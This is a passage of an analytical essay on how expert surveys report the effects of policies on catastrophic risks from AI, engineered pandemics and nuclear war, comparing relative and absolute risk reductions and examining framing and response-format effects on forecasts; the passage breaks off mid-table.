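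Risks with low baselines would provide a better test. Six of the 24 had less than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and none of the 24 fell below 5% with mitigations. For those six, the absolute reduction was therefore less than 5 percentage points and the relative reduction less than 50%. These limits shrink with the baseline, so a risk that started at 8% can have lost at most 3 points, or 37.5%, which is less than most of the risks in the table lost. If mitigations remove a smaller share of small risks, a constant risk ratio would exaggerate their effect on those risks. But the question format may have kept estimates from falling below 5%, because people who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may leave a few in the last one even when they think catastrophe is very unlikely.

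These comparisons are between average figures for different risks, so they don't show whether two people who disagree about the size of one risk agree about the share that mitigations would remove. The experts' comments suggest that they didn't always agree about that share. One said that pragmatic measures would reduce the risk from misalignment only "by a relatively small amount", although on average the panel expected them to cut it nearly in half. The study's data are public, and the experts rated each risk under both scenarios, so a researcher could calculate each expert's risk ratio and see whether it changes with the baseline.

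That calculation would have to exclude some experts. One who commented on unfair discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm under business as usual, which left none for catastrophe. This expert's relative reduction in the chance of catastrophe is undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. The expert still expected mitigations to help, lowering the chance of severe harm from 30% to 20%.

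The bigger problem with using the results is that nobody knows which policies they describe. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they worried that a more specific one, such as spending a given percentage of GDP, would anchor experts to a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, which adds noise to the comparison. In a trial of the survey with six people, participants took the description to mean realistic steps in the near future. An expert on discrimination had in mind bias audits, more diverse training data, human oversight and basic compliance with regulations. Another, writing about toxic content, listed safety filters, better moderation, labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. Different risks call for different measures, but two experts rating the same risk could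 also have imagined different ones. If one expects a 60% reduction and the other 20%, they may disagree about how well a policy works, or they may be thinking of different policies.

The authors also say that they didn't ask which mitigations would work, how easy each risk would be to reduce or what any of it would cost, and they suggest a separate Delphi study for those questions. They emphasise the risk that would remain after mitigation. Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. They say many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

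Choosing specialists in AI risk may have inflated the probabilities. The study acknowledges that these specialists may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own areas. If the panel overstated the risk threefold in both scenarios, the absolute reductions in the table are three times too large, but the relative reductions are correct. If it overstated only the baseline, both measures are too high.

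Saeri and colleagues also summarised the same answers as an average harm score, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. Mitigations lowered the average by between 0.36 and 0.53 for every risk, which makes them look about equally effective everywhere. But this score treats all the steps between levels as equal. Moving ten percentage points of probability from catastrophic to severe harm lowers it by 0.1, and so does moving ten points from minor to negligible harm, even if that only means losing $5,000 instead of $500,000.

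### Named safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked about measures that companies and governments could adopt. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

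The question about safeguards used a different scenario, in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that scenario and 0.4% with safeguards in place. The safeguards would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse). They would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

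The summary gives probabilities, so readers can calculate both the absolute and relative reductions. The safeguards lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. They also reverse 89% of the 0.95 points that AI had added to the original 0.3%, which is why the summary can describe them as coming close to cancelling the effect of AI. The 68% and 89% figures describe the same forecasts with different denominators. The study's abstract mentions the rise to 1.5% and the fall to 0.4% but leaves out the 1.25%. A reader could easily compare those two figures and mistakenly calculate a 73% reduction, using a baseline from one scenario and a residual risk from another.

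The median expert expects the safeguards to remove most of the danger in that scenario, which is much clearer from "68%" than from "0.85 percentage points". But 68% alone doesn't show how likely an epidemic would be without the safeguards.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 forecasters about a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the novices with access to LLMs and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forecasters then imagined that a later trial had found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The ratio between forecasts this small is sensitive to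 rounding.

Parry and colleagues call this a twofold increase, though 0.7 divided by 0.3 is 2.3. If both medians are rounded to one decimal place, the true ratio could be from 1.9 to 3. The absolute increase is much more certain, at between 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points. The question was about what AI can do rather than a policy, but a survey of policies would have the same difficulty at baselines this low.

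Individual baselines again varied widely. At first, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts brought their estimates noticeably closer together.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites an estimate for a policy aimed at AI catastrophe in general, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, a rapid 18-month climb to far more powerful AI has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a "safety-case regime", outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating, and the government limits that risk. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 40%, an absolute reduction of 35 percentage points and a relative reduction of 47%.

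These numbers are one group's judgement, and *Agreements Have a Clock* uses them as illustrations, not as estimates of the actual risk. It also considers a baseline of 25%, from which no policy could remove 35 points. At that baseline, the regime would leave a risk of 13.3% if it had the same risk ratio, or 6.9% if it had the same odds ratio. The two results differ this much because the original example starts from such a high baseline. Unlike these AI studies, a survey about nuclear risk reported both measures.

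### Faster and slower AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and looked at 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers if progress is slow, but can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid. The panel's median forecasts of the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people were as follows.

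| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 pp | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 pp | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 pp | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. As the date gets later, the ratio shrinks and the difference grows, so the effect of rapid progress depends on the date by either measure. One possible reason is that the scenarios describe progress only up to 2030. A world where AI improves slowly until then may catch up over the following 20 years and face many of the same dangers.

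A policy to slow AI down would remove four fifths of the risk by 2100 only if rapid progress were otherwise certain, the policy were sure to prevent it, and the risk depended only on speed. If rapid and slow progress were instead equally likely without the policy, and the policy lowered the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 40%, the total risk would fall from 6% to 5.2% on the panel's figures for 2100. This is an absolute reduction of 0.8 percentage points and a relative reduction of 13%.

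Like the earlier forecasts of AI risk, these already take expected policy into account. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panel members thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The difference also can't be read simply as the effect of speed, because a forecast that assumes slow progress also reflects what slow progress would imply about the world. Progress may be slow because powerful AI is very hard to build, in which case dangerous systems might be unlikely even if developers rushed. If powerful AI were easy to build, a policy that slowed it might do much less good than the forecasts suggest.

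Questions about laws can have the same problem, because governments tend to act when they are frightened. Suppose a serious AI accident happens in one future in five. In those futures, the risk of a later catastrophe is 30% without a new law, and lawmakers have an 80% chance of passing one. In the other futures, the risk without the law is 5%, and the chance of it passing is 10%. The law halves the risk in both cases, so passing it in every future would lower the overall risk from 10% to 5%.

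Suppose researchers ask an expert who knows all of this how likely a catastrophe is if the law passes, and how likely it is if the law doesn't pass. The risk is 10.8% across the futures in which the law passes, two thirds of which have had an accident, and 6.3% across the futures in which it doesn't. Both answers are correct, but a reader who compared them would conclude that a law which halves the risk makes catastrophe about 70% more likely. Researchers can avoid this by telling respondents to assume that a coin toss decides whether the law passes.

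## What does a nuclear risk survey that reported both measures show?

Arms control treaties raise the same problem as laws that governments pass after an accident. If the United States and Russia signed an agreement to limit their arsenals, a forecaster might think nuclear war less likely because there would be fewer weapons to use, or because the signing suggested that relations had improved. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) told participants to consider only the effect of having fewer weapons. They also published each policy's effect as both a relative and an absolute reduction, for two groups with different baselines. Readers can therefore see how much of a disagreement about a policy comes from the difference in baselines.

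### How the survey worked

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, released the survey results in October 2024. In the first of two questionnaires, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among a separate sample of 401 members of the public. Experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

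All but one of the experts and two of the superforecasters went on to complete the second questionnaire, which covered 23 policies. Every participant assessed these six:

- a secure communications network that the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could use in a crisis
- "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear-armed state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake and plans how to prevent them
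- an agreement between the US, Russia, China, France and the UK on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with a halt to the riskiest uses
- ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests by every nuclear-armed state
- a treaty in which the same five countries, India and Pakistan stop producing material for nuclear weapons
- an end to the US president's power to order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval

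Participants also said how the risk would change if all six happened.

The instruction to count only causal effects applied to policies. In the first questionnaire, participants said how their forecasts would change if they knew that certain events would happen, and they could count anything the event would reveal about the world. Learning that China would invade Taiwan would multiply the median expert's forecast by about 2.3, but that isn't an estimate of how much preventing an invasion would reduce the risk.

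### Relative and absolute reductions side by side

The table gives each group's median answers.

| Policy | Experts' risk ratio | Superforecasters' risk ratio | Experts' absolute reduction | Superforecasters' absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 pp | 0.1 pp |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 pp | 0.1 pp |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.5 pp | 0.04 pp |
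| Nuclear test ban | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 pp | 0.01 pp |
| End to production of weapons material | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.01 pp | 0.01 pp |
| End to president's sole authority | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.1 pp | 0.02 pp |
| All six together | 0.5 | 0.58 | 2 pp | 0.3 pp |

The experts expect the six policies together to remove 50% of the risk and the superforecasters expect them to remove 42%. In percentage points, the experts' figure is nearly seven times as high. Somebody who saw only the absolute reductions might conclude that the groups disagree profoundly about whether these policies work, when they mostly disagree about how likely a nuclear catastrophe is. (The absolute reductions aren't exactly the median baseline times the median relative reduction, because medians don't multiply in that way.)

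Suppose a researcher had surveyed only the experts and wanted to estimate the superforecasters' answers from the superforecasters' 1% baseline. For the communications network, applying the experts' 25% relative reduction would give 0.25 percentage points, two and a half times the superforecasters' actual answer. Using the experts' absolute reduction of 0.85 points would give eight and a half times that answer. For all six policies together, the experts' relative reduction of one half would give 0.5 points, compared with the superforecasters' actual 0.3. The experts' absolute reduction of 2 points could not be applied at all, because it is larger than the 1% baseline.

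A constant risk ratio is therefore the better guess here, but it isn't correct. The experts expected a larger relative reduction from every policy, and for three of the six it was about three times as large as the superforecasters'. If people gave high baselines because they thought the problem was hard to solve, the experts would have expected smaller relative reductions. Perhaps people who work on nuclear policy have more faith in it, or know more about what it can do. The two groups differ in much more than their baselines, so the comparison can't show that a higher baseline leads people to expect a larger relative effect.

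Absolute medians are least informative for the policies that participants thought weakest. 42% of the experts and 35% of the superforecasters expected an end to the production of weapons material to have no effect on the risk. With so many answers of zero, the median is one of the smallest reductions above zero, and in percentage points the smallest reductions tend to come from people whose baseline risk estimates are tiny. This is probably why both groups have a median of 0.01 points for this policy, although the relative reduction is 9% for the experts and 3% for the superforecasters. It would also explain why the experts' median for the test ban is five times as large in points, although the relative reduction, 10%, is almost the same.

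Among the policies for particular regions, experts gave a median risk ratio of 0.8 both to an agreement between the US and China to announce missile launches and to regular exchanges of military information between India and Pakistan. But the median absolute reduction was 2 percentage points for the launch agreement and 0.05 for the exchanges, a nearly 40-fold difference. Participants had chosen which region to answer questions about, so different people assessed the two policies. All nine experts who assessed the launch agreement expected it to reduce the risk, while about a third of those who assessed the exchanges expected no effect. The gap in percentage points may therefore reflect differences between the respondents more than differences between the policies.

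The answers for all six policies together give a rough check on whether each policy removes a constant share of whatever risk is left. If it did, the six separate risk ratios would multiply to the combined ratio. The experts' ratios multiply to 0.35, but their combined ratio was 0.5, which suggests they expected the policies to overlap. That is plausible, because the communications network and the failsafe reviews could both prevent the same accidental war. The superforecasters' ratios multiply to 0.64, and their combined ratio was 0.58. Group medians from separate questions needn't combine like one person's answers, so this is only weak evidence that the experts expect overlap and the superforecasters don't.

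### Disagreement within the groups

The experts disagreed far more about absolute reductions than about relative ones. For all six policies together, the middle half of the experts estimated relative reductions between 31% and 80%, and absolute reductions between 0.18 and 5 percentage points. The top of the range is 2.6 times the bottom for relative reductions and 28 times the bottom for absolute ones. Most of the extra spread comes from the experts' baselines, whose middle half ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Superforecasters show the same pattern, with relative reductions between 24% and 75% and absolute reductions between 0.09 and 1.5 points.

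Relative reductions look so similar partly because they can't exceed 100%. An expert who expects a 31% reduction still disagrees seriously with one who expects 80%, because the first thinks 69% of the risk would remain and the second only 20%. For the communications network alone, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from a 10% to a 51% reduction.

Two experts put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at zero. A policy can't lower that, so Williams and colleagues included them in the absolute results with reductions of zero. Their relative reductions are undefined, so the relative results leave them out. Two people out of 98 can hardly change the median. But in an AI survey that asked for whole percentages, many sceptics might answer zero, and the relative results would then describe only the people who were more worried.

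The researchers also deleted all the policy-effect answers of 12 experts and one superforecaster who had made at least three apparent errors. For five of the six policies, they counted an answer as an error if it said the policy would increase the risk without giving a reason that explained it. After the deletions, nobody in either group expected any of those five policies to increase the risk. The rule didn't cover ending the president's sole authority, which 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters expected to do harm, for example by slowing the US response in a crisis. Many of the deleted answers were probably mistakes, but the rule may also have removed some genuine fears that a policy would backfire, and such fears matter most at low baselines.

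### Do people with higher baselines expect different relative effects?

Neither the medians nor the ranges show whether people with higher baselines tend to expect larger or smaller relative reductions. Williams and colleagues tested whether several other factors predicted the relative effects people gave, but they didn't test baselines. The abstract of a later article, Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), repeats the 5% and 1% medians and again puts crisis communication first among the policies, but it doesn't compare baselines with relative reductions either.

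The survey's researchers averaged each person's risk ratios for five of the policies, leaving out the one on the president's sole authority, and compared opposing camps on four questions about nuclear weapons. Experts who thought a first nuclear strike would very probably escalate had a median baseline of 5.5%, against 3% for those who thought escalation could be prevented, but their typical risk ratios were almost the same, at 0.77 and 0.78. Across all eight camps, median baselines ranged from 2% to 10%, while typical risk ratios ranged only from 0.70 to 0.80. This fits the idea that relative effects don't depend much on the baseline, although the camps overlap and each contains people with very different baselines.

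Baselines varied more widely when experts were grouped by how well they predicted the median expert's forecast. The (worst) third had a median baseline of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the best third. Participants' accuracy on this task did not correlate significantly with their average risk ratio. Some correlation would be likely if high baselines went with much larger or smaller relative effects. This test is imperfect because the lowest baselines were in the middle third, and a modest link could easily go unnoticed with about 100 experts.

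Relative effects also varied for reasons largely unrelated to baselines. Experts with more years in the field expected the policies to achieve less, but their baselines didn't differ significantly from those of newer experts.

A researcher with the individual answers could plot each person's relative reduction against their baseline. The plot would need careful interpretation, because an error in the baseline affects both numbers. Someone who means to type 1% but types 10%, then gives 0.5% with the policy in place, appears to have a high baseline and a relative reduction of 95%. Errors like this would make the two measures look correlated even if they weren't.

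### What $500 million would do to the chance of adoption

Participants also estimated the chance that governments would adopt each policy, with and without $500 million for a non-profit group campaigning for it. For the communications network, the experts' median estimate rose from 15% without the funding to 25% with it, and the superforecasters' rose from 10% to 18%. The groups differed more on failsafe reviews, where the experts' median rose from 15% to 30% and the superforecasters' from 7% to 10%.

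These figures don't quite match the estimates of what the policies would achieve. Participants assumed the network would be working by 2030 when they estimated its effect, but the adoption forecasts ran to 2033. A network that started in 2033 would have 12 years instead of 15 to prevent a catastrophe by 2045, so it would probably remove less risk. The researchers also advise against using the results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of a policy's value could come from preventing wars that kill far more than 10 million people.

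The chance of adoption affects the relative reductions too, because the survey compared the risk under each policy with participants' ordinary forecasts, which already allow for the chance of adoption, instead of with the risk without the policy. The experts' median answers for the network were a forecast of 5%, a 25% reduction and a 15% chance of adoption. For someone who gave those answers, the risk without the network would be about 5.2%, and the network would reduce it by 28%. The correction is small because adoption is unlikely; with a 50% chance of adoption, the reduction would be 40%.

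### From nuclear war to AI

The correction could be much larger for AI because some AI policies have a good chance of adoption, so an AI survey should ask respondents for the baseline directly. The rest of the nuclear survey's design would transfer easily. An AI survey could describe specific policies, tell respondents to count only causal effects, and publish both measures along with the individual answers.

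Low probabilities would cause more trouble. Most of the typing errors that Williams and colleagues corrected were missing decimal points or the wrong number of zeros in very small forecasts. If someone with a baseline of 0.05% thinks a policy would lower it to 0.04% but types 0.004%, the relative reduction changes from 20% to 92%. Many AI sceptics have baselines about this low, so such errors could distort their relative reductions even more than their absolute ones.

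AI experts and superforecasters may not agree as closely about relative effects, because they already disagree more about the baseline. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 8% among nuclear experts and 4% among superforecasters. For the same outcome caused by AI, the experts' median was nearly six times the superforecasters'. Forecasts of nuclear risk can differ by much more, though. In March 2022, eight accomplished forecasters estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

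Participants who expected little from failsafe reviews often said that accidents contribute little to the risk of nuclear war. They disagreed with the others about what share of catastrophes the policy could prevent. Nuclear experts can at least argue about that share using decades of false alarms, crises and hotlines between governments. AI experts have no comparable record, and some disagree about whether the systems a law would regulate will ever be dangerous. The nuclear survey is good evidence that two groups can roughly agree about relative effects while disagreeing fivefold about the baseline, but it gives little reason to expect a set of AI policies to halve the risk or cut it by any other particular fraction.

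## Do people answer consistently when the same effect is framed differently?

In the nuclear survey, each participant's relative and absolute reductions came from the same two forecasts. If the survey had instead asked participants for a multiplier or a number of percentage points, their answers might have implied different effects.

Wording could matter both when experts make forecasts and when policymakers read them. An expert may give numbers that contradict the ones they would give in another format. A minister may be keener on a policy when told it would halve a risk than when told it would cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points, even if both descriptions come from the same forecast. Medical researchers have run dozens of experiments on how people react to equivalent descriptions. There is much less evidence on whether experts' own answers are consistent across formats, although that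 matters more for survey design.

### Reactions to relative and absolute reductions

In one experiment, 470 patients in the waiting room of a rural hospital clinic chose between two medicines for an imaginary serious disease. The medicines worked equally well, but the questionnaire described the benefit of one in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. About 57% of the patients chose the medicine described in relative terms and 15% chose the other. Only 16% said they didn't mind which they took. Answers to further questions suggested that patients ignored the underlying risk of the disease and assumed it was 100%.

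A 50% relative reduction removes 50 percentage points only if the baseline is 100%. Someone who assumed that a policy halving the risk of AI catastrophe removes 50 percentage points would overestimate its absolute effect fivefold if the baseline were 20%, and more than 800-fold if it were 0.12%.

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* combines 35 studies of how people respond to different presentations of the same risks. It reports differences between formats in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary. People found a treatment more persuasive by 0.66 standard deviations when they read the relative reduction in risk instead of the absolute reduction. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical reader of the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who read the absolute one. Readers of the relative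 figure also thought the reduction was larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, but they understood it no better.

Professional training seems to do little to reduce framing effects. Cochrane found no overall difference between health professionals and the public. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a trial in which researchers posted questionnaires to every doctor in Geneva and to 1,121 recent hospital patients. Both groups thought a treatment was most beneficial when they read the relative reduction in deaths and least beneficial when they read the absolute survival rates, and the bias was about as strong in doctors as in patients. People who saw the relative reduction together with the absolute figures for both deaths and survival judged the benefit most accurately.

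*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* reports a particularly large effect. General practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication to prevent death from cardiovascular disease. When told it would cut the ten-year risk by 50%, 68% said they would take it. When told it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% did.

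Some of that gap may be reasonable. Only the second wording told the doctors that the risk was 2%. Those who read the first had to guess, and halving a risk of 10% or 20% would be well worthwhile. The second wording also counted survival instead of death, which can change people's choices by itself. The experiment therefore shows how much a relative figure can mislead when the baseline is missing, but not how doctors would react to two descriptions with the same information.

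The size of the framing effect varies a good deal across other experiments, and a pooled analysis of 31 of them found that the exact wording of the relative and absolute reductions explained much of the variation. Another review, *Describing treatment effects to patients*, found that framing still had an effect in the better studies and in studies of real decisions, but that the evidence from these was less convincing. None of the comparisons that Cochrane reviewed measured what people went on to do, and none of the studies involved policymakers.

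This evidence is a good reason never to publish a relative reduction in AI risk without its baseline. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) give the same advice for statistics in general in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*. But the baseline may not be enough. *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* reports that the public was largely insensitive to the size of a relative reduction, with or without the baseline. Giving the risk with and without the policy may work better. According to a review cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions about Taking Statins*, people judged a treatment's effect more accurately from the percentage risks with and without treatment than from a relative reduction and its baseline.

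### Confusing shares with amounts

The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that people have a general tendency to confuse proportions with differences. In one experiment in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (Baron, 1997), people said how much of an imaginary government windfall they would spend on reducing various risks. Their answers didn't depend on whether the question gave the reduction as a percentage or as a number of lives, although they knew that some risks were more common than others. In another experiment, people were less willing to pay for medical insurance that would cure a fixed number of patients if the disease also had many incurable victims.

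Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) found a similar pattern in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, in which 54 students played officials choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by providing clean water to Rwandan refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. When the students compared each with programmes for transport and jobs, they favoured the small-camp programme more strongly. At the end, nearly all of them confirmed that the two water programmes would save the same number of people, but 44% still said it was better to save lives in the small camp, while 14% preferred the large one.

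In a second experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive. The plane would meet 45% of the need in a small camp but only 2% in a large one, and the students thought it would do more good in the small camp.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with 4,799 people. The second experiment's result replicated in both attempts. The first experiment's result failed to replicate three times, and each time people preferred the programme that would save a smaller share of a larger group. Ziano and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on how people compare the options. We can therefore be fairly confident that the size of the whole problem affects how people value a fixed number of lives, but not that a larger share always seems better. People might be similarly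 inconsistent about a policy that reduces the risk of AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point. That is half of a 2% risk and a twentieth of a 20% risk, and either could seem more impressive depending on what other information people saw with it.

These experiments are about what people value, not what they forecast, but *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a habit that could affect forecasts too. When asked for a quantity, people often respond with a general sense of how important the subject is. In one study, New Zealanders rated government services either by their total usefulness or by their usefulness per dollar. The two sets of ratings were equally strongly correlated with what the services cost, even though a huge programme can be very useful overall and poor value per dollar.

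In another study, people rated the seriousness of various types of death as multiples of a standard sum of money. The sum was $10,000 for some people and $1 million for others, but both groups gave about the same multiples, so the implied dollar values differed about a hundredfold.

An expert on AI could do the same with a policy. Suppose someone with a baseline of 20% thinks a policy would be fairly helpful, and the number 10 feels about right. If asked how many percentage points the policy would remove, they say 10, which is half of the risk. If asked for the relative reduction, they say 10%, which is only 2 points. Researchers who asked only one of these questions would not notice the contradiction.

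### Percentages and "1 in X"

A survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides evidence that format affects estimates of extinction risk. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates of the risk by 2100 fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

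| Median answer, by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X" | Ratio of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The gap between the formats is thousands of times larger than the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 debate. The lower figures are hard to take literally as what people believe. If the chance of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million in every 78-year period, humanity could expect to last for more than a billion years. A 5% chance in each period implies about 1,500 years. Few respondents can have had either lifespan in mind, and many may have had no definite probability in mind until the researchers asked for one.

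The follow-up changed both the format (to "1 in X") and the examples, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from each. One reader of the results thought that a list of very unlikely events would make anyone give a lower number. Another thought the format would be enough, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. When the survey asked for percentages, the public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%. The format didn't stop people from giving very small numbers, which is some evidence that percentages alone don't explain the gap.

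The survey's respondents gave far lower risks in the "1 in X" format. This is compatible with Schneider and colleagues' report that a risk generally seems greater as "1 in 20" than as "5%". If 1 in 1,000 sounds more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" has to choose a much larger X to convey the same feeling.

It isn't clear how far this applies to experts. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, speaking personally, thought the tournament's main participants would be less affected, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The forecasts partly support this, since the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, even though they answered in percentages.

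But "less affected" could still mean a large effect, as one critic replied. The experts' median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 3%. If a change of format lowered it by a factor of 1,000, far less than the public's answers moved, it would become about 1 in 33,000. The tournament didn't test whether changing the format would change its experts' answers. They barely changed their minds over four months of discussion, but this shows only that their answers were stable in one format.

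The institute's researchers knew before the tournament that the choice of format was a problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) devotes a section to choosing tools for eliciting probabilities. After the tournament, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts as one of five topics for future research, and the staff member said that a project on them was under way. The institute doesn't appear to have published any results from it. One of its researchers has worked with several universities to compare formats for forecasting continuous quantities, but that is a different problem from distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million.

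In the public survey, the median probability of AI extinction was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in the "1 in X" format. The ratio hardly changed, even though the probabilities fell by a factor of more than half a million. If policy effects behaved the same way, people would say in either format that a policy halves the risk, but the absolute reduction would be 1 percentage point for someone who started at 2% and about 1 in 60 million for someone who started at 1 in 30 million. This is only one pair of medians, and neither question was about a policy, but it suggests that a ratio could stay about the same under a change of format that makes the absolute reduction meaningless.

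### How format could distort policy effects

A slider that allows only whole percentages hides very small reductions and also distorts the answers of people with considerably higher baselines. The table shows what researchers would record if six experts each thought a policy would exactly halve the risk and rounded both probabilities to the nearest whole percentage.

| True baseline | True risk with policy | Recorded answers | Recorded relative reduction |
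|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.06% | 0% and 0% | undefined |
| 0.8% | 0.4% | 1% and 0% | 100% |
| 1.2% | 0.6% | 1% and 1% | 0% |
| 2.6% | 1.3% | 3% and 1% | 67% |
| 5.2% | 2.6% | 5% and 3% | 40% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% and 10% | 50% |

All six experts agree, but in the survey they appear to disagree about almost everything except the policy's effect on a 20% risk. Averaging their answers might not help, because the rounding errors depend on which baselines are common in the group.

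Letting people type decimals solves this problem, but people are still drawn to round numbers. "Half" is the obvious answer for somebody who thinks a policy would make a big difference but has no model of how much. Suppose two experts both have a baseline of 20%, and on reflection one would say the policy cuts the risk by 40% and the other by 60%. If both answer "half", the survey records an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points for each, when their considered views are 8 and 12. Rounding therefore makes people seem to agree more than they do. The nuclear experts' median risk ratios were mostly round numbers such as 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9, which suggests the experts chose from a short list of convenient numbers.

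Round numbers for small probabilities are often powers of ten. A sceptic who starts at 0.01% and wants to give a lower figure may choose 0.001%, a relative reduction of 90%, without meaning that the policy is extraordinarily effective.

A small baseline can also lead people to answer that nothing would change. If the sceptic thinks a policy would remove a third of that 0.01%, the correct answer is 0.0067%, which is awkward to give and differs from the baseline by only 1 in 30,000. It's easier to type 0.01% again. That answer may mean that the policy would do nothing, or that the risk is too small for the change to be worth recording. If enough sceptics did this, they would appear in a survey to expect policies to remove a smaller share of the risk than other people do, even if they didn't. This could partly explain why the nuclear survey's superforecasters expected smaller relative reductions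 than its experts did.

People may also anchor on their own first answer, adjusting too little from it. Suppose a survey asks for the baseline risk and then, on the same page, for the risk with the policy. Someone who answers 20% to the first question may answer 15% to the second, when they would have said 10% if they had considered it separately. That would understate the policy's effect at any baseline. Putting the questions on separate pages reduces anchoring but makes accidental contradictions more likely.

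The "1 in X" format makes halving easy, since 1 in 800 becomes 1 in 1,600. But the number gets larger as the risk gets smaller, and Schneider and colleagues warn that readers sometimes take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500. A respondent who made that mistake while trying to halve a risk would double it. With a fixed denominator, larger numbers always mean larger risks. For example, a baseline of 0.12% is 1,200 in a million, and half of it is 600 in a million. However, "in a million" may itself suggest that the answer should be small.

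### A test for experts

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether experts give consistent answers about AI policies in different formats. It wouldn't be difficult to run. The researchers would need to describe a single policy, outcome and date, and tell the participants to suppose that a coin toss decides whether governments adopt the policy. They would then assign AI experts and superforecasters at random to four groups:

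| | Everyday examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in percentages, with decimals | Group 1 | Group 2 |
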